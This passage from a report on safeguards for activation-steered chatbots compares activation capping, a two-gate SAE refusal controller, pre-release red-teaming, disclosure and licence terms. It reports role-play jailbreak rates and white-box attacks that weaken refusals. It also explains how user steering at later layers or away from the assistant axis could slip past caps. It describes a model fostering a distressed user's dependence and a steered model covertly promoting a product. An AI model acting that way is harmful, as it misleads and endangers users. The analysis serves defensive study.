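### Keeping the model near its usual character

Activation capping limits the model's activity instead of the user's slider. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues developed it in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) to stop chatbots from drifting out of their normal assistant character. They worked with three open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B.

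They asked each model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and to answer 240 questions as each one. They recorded the model's average activity when it was fully in character, and again when it answered as itself. The assistant axis is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{x}_{\text{characters}}$$

The amount of activity along this direction indicates how close the model is to its usual assistant character. Capping works like Neuronpedia's Projection Cap, but as a floor instead of a ceiling. With $v$ scaled to a length of 1 and a threshold $\tau$, it changes the activity $x$ to:

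$$x' = x - \min(x \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)\,v$$

With a threshold of 5, an amount of 7 stays the same and an amount of 2 rises to 5.

To choose the threshold, Lu and colleagues measured where 912,000 replies, some in the model's normal voice and some in character, fell along the axis. A threshold at the 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. They found that the cap was useful only when it acted on several layers at once, and settled on layers 56 to 71 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B and layers 46 to 53 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B.

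They tested the cap on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that told the model to play a character likely to help with a harmful request. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping cut that rate by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

A 60% cut is a large improvement, but from rates that high it would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of the replies harmful. The researchers also used the same tests to choose the threshold and layers, so the result may somewhat overstate the improvement.

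The cap helped in ordinary conversations too. In one simulated chat, Llama gradually presented itself as a distressed user's special companion and missed clear signs of a crisis. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with the cap on, Llama recognised the distress and encouraged the user to seek out other people.

The axis measures how far a model is from its assistant character, not how harmful it is. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, although the demon gave more harmful replies. A model could also promote an agenda without leaving its assistant character. A polite, well-organised answer that recommends Harbour Tea might stay above the threshold throughout.

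*ContextEcho* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It found that models drifted out of their assistant character during coding sessions of thousands of steps. Lu and colleagues had found that coding kept models in character, but their conversations lasted no more than 15 turns. In *ContextEcho*, steering Qwen 3 32B along the axis restored its measured position, but judges' scores showed that its behaviour had not recovered.

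The threshold also depends on language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, calculated a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. The cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, while two calculations of the English axis had a similarity of 0.969. In all 30 other languages, the model's average activity when it answered as itself fell below the English threshold. An English cap would therefore tend to alter even ordinary replies in those languages, although the researchers didn't measure how the replies would change.

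### A controller that steers only when needed

Yeon and colleagues took a different approach, using an SAE to steer the model towards refusing when a conversation looks dangerous. They argue that refusal is spread over many related directions, which an ordinary SAE may break into fragments. They therefore trained theirs to minimise four things at once:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda_1\|h\|_1 + \lambda_2 E_{\text{harm}} + \lambda_3\sum_j w_j^{\top} G\, w_j$$

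The first two terms, the reconstruction error and the sum of the feature values, are standard for an SAE. $E_{\text{harm}}$ is the error in predicting from the features whether a prompt is harmful. The last term uses a table $G$ of which numbers in the activity tend to be high or low on the same prompts. It grows when a feature's direction $w_j$ treats two such numbers very differently. The constants $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ set how much their terms count.

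The researchers then kept about 5,200 directions, roughly 2% of the total. A direction had to fit the pattern in $G$, help predict harm, and reduce harmful replies in a trial without causing many needless refusals. The trial avoids the main weakness of automated labels because it tests what a direction does when someone steers with it.

Two gates decide when to use these directions:

1. Before the model replies, the input gate estimates the risk from the prompt. If the risk is high, the user gets a standard refusal. If it is low, the model answers without steering. In between, the second gate takes over.
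2. While the model writes, the continuation gate estimates the risk at every token. It turns steering on after several high estimates in a row and off after several low ones, so that one odd word doesn't switch it back and forth.

The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B without safety training, using the same score as for Llama Guard.

| Protection | Score on JailbreakBench | Tokens per second |
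|---|---|---|
| None | −8.2 | 208.3 |
| Llama Guard on prompts and replies | 69.6 | 45.1 |
| Two gates with an ordinary SAE | 58.8 | 181.8 |
| Two gates with the new SAE | 78.9 | 170.9 |

The new SAE did better than Llama Guard and slowed the model much less. It lowered scores on three tests of knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics by an average of 4.2 points. Both gates contributed to the result. The score fell to 61.7 when steering was always on, partly because the model refused more harmless requests.

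Automated attacks weakened the protection. The model still refused 71% to 88% of harmful requests when the attacker didn't know how the controller worked. When the attacker knew the controller's directions, weights and thresholds, refusals fell to 51.9%. A host using this method would therefore have good reason to keep those details private.

### When the user controls the steering too

In these experiments, neither method was tested against a user who could also steer the model. The attackers could send prompts but couldn't change the model's activity, even when Yeon and colleagues gave them the controller's settings. Chanin and colleagues invited Neuronpedia's visitors to try to break the capped Llama, which they called "not unbreakable of course", but the visitors could supply only conversations and couldn't add their own steering.

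The formula for capping suggests that it could often fail to block a user's steering. Adding a feature at strength $\alpha$ changes the amount along the assistant axis by $\alpha\rho$, where $\rho$ is the feature's similarity to the axis. With a similarity of 0.02, steering at strength 10 changes that amount by only 0.2. At that layer, the cap can undo at most this 0.2 and leaves the rest of the steering in place. It might still reduce some of the effects in later layers, if they move the model away from its assistant character.

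The layer at which the user steers also matters. Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B works at layer 50, before the capped layers, but someone who uploads a vector to Neuronpedia chooses the layer and could pick one after them. A user might also steer along the assistant axis itself, as Yoo and colleagues did in nine languages with a jailbreak prompt that asks for a harmful character. The rate of harmful help was 51.1% without steering, 22.9% when steering towards the assistant and 57.7% when steering away from it. A host that offered the axis to users would need to block negative strengths.

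The two-gate controller might misjudge the risk, because its gates read the model's activity, which the user's steering would have altered. A host could instead run an unsteered copy of the model on the same conversation and take the risk estimates from that copy. This would need more computing power, and these studies did not test it.

### Testing a variant before release

Xiong and colleagues recommend red-teaming steered models and including steering in safety audits before deployment. Korznikov and colleagues suggest automated audits of steering vectors, or training models to withstand steering. Goodfire promised regular safety audits and red-teaming exercises, but McGrath's page doesn't mention testing the variants that customers saved.

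Testing one finished, steered variant of a model is much easier than screening a menu of concepts, because the variant's settings are fixed. Running it through JailbreakBench takes only 100 replies, plus another 100 from the unsteered model for comparison.

A clean result still leaves some doubt. If a variant complied with 3% of harmful requests, a random sample of 100 would have about a 5% chance of containing no failures:

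$$(1 - 0.03)^{100} \approx 0.05$$

After 100 refusals in a row, the tester can be fairly confident that the model complies with fewer than 3% of requests of that kind. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 refusals in a row. The sample should include simple jailbreaks, given their effect on Li and colleagues' Qwen model, and every language the chatbot will serve. The developer would also need to repeat the test after changing a strength or adding a feature.

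Finding a hidden agenda depends more on access to the settings than on the number of replies. As the Harbour Tea example showed, an outsider may need a huge number of conversations to detect a slant that appears only under certain conditions. An auditor who could open the variant would see which features the developer had changed and under what conditions, and could then test those conditions with far fewer replies. The auditor would also need the developer's program, because an inserted prompt like the one in the Coca-Cola demonstration wouldn't be among the feature changes.

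### Telling people that a model is steered

Anthropic's capping demonstration on Neuronpedia labels one chat as the publicly available Llama 3.3 70B with no capping and the other as the capped version, described as better at staying "assistant-like". Disclosure is easy here because people visit the page to compare the two.

Similar disclosure to customers of a business that uses a steered chatbot is only a proposal. Customers would learn what they need to know from a notice such as "This assistant recommends our own drinks." A notice with only the words "this model is steered" wouldn't help them much, because it would apply equally to a model steered to be safer and one steered to sell tea.

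A host like Ember could add a general notice automatically, since it receives the feature changes with each request. But it might not know their purpose, so a specific notice depends on the developer being honest. Disclosure also doesn't stop someone who wants dangerous content and already knows the model is steered.

### What Goodfire's terms and the Llama licence required

Goodfire's *Terms of Use* (2024) date from 21 September, four days before the research preview opened. They allowed only lawful, personal and non-commercial use of the website, and made users responsible for what they typed and what the model produced. They also prohibited impersonating other people and sending advertising without Goodfire's written consent. Goodfire could suspend anyone's access for any reason.

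The terms didn't require users to tell anyone that a model was steered. The advertising rule mentions junk mail, chain letters and spam, so it probably wasn't meant to cover a chatbot's recommendations. The terms were also for a website, and they predate Ember by three months. A limit to personal, non-commercial use makes sense for a public demonstration but not for an interface that companies such as Rakuten used.

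Anyone who uses Goodfire's downloadable SAE for Llama 3.3 70B agrees to the Llama 3.3 Community License, according to its model card. The card adds no rules about steering or disclosure. Terms and licences give a company grounds to act against someone who breaks them, but the company first has to find out about the breach. That is harder with a downloaded file than with a hosted service, where the host can see the requests.

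### Which safeguard covers which harm

In the table, "dangerous content" means harmful text that a user deliberately steers the model to write. "Weakened refusals" are a side effect of steering for some other purpose.

| Safeguard and its use so far | Dangerous content | Weakened refusals | Hidden agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter (Ember) | Misses harmful steering with an innocent prompt | Blocks harmful requests it recognises | No protection |
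| Output filter (Ember) | Blocks harmful text it recognises | Blocks the reply, but doesn't restore the refusal | No protection |
| Researcher access (offered by Goodfire) | Indirect, by checking the feature filter | Indirect, by allowing comparisons | No protection |
| Strength limit (Goodfire's preview) | Prevents only the most extreme steering | May help if stricter than fluency requires | Little protection |
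| Activation capping (research and a Neuronpedia demonstration) | Reduces harm from role-play jailbreaks; untested against user steering | Untested | Little protection if the model stays in its assistant character |
| Two-gate controller (research) | Strong against prompts; untested against user steering | Untested | No protection |
| Testing a variant (proposal) | Little protection if users can change the steering later | Good for the kinds of request tested | Good if the auditor can read the settings and program |
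| Disclosure (Neuronpedia demonstration; proposed for businesses) | No protection | Little protection | Good if the notice is honest and specific |
| Terms and licences (Goodfire and Meta) | Grounds to act afterwards | Little protection | Little protection without a duty to disclose |
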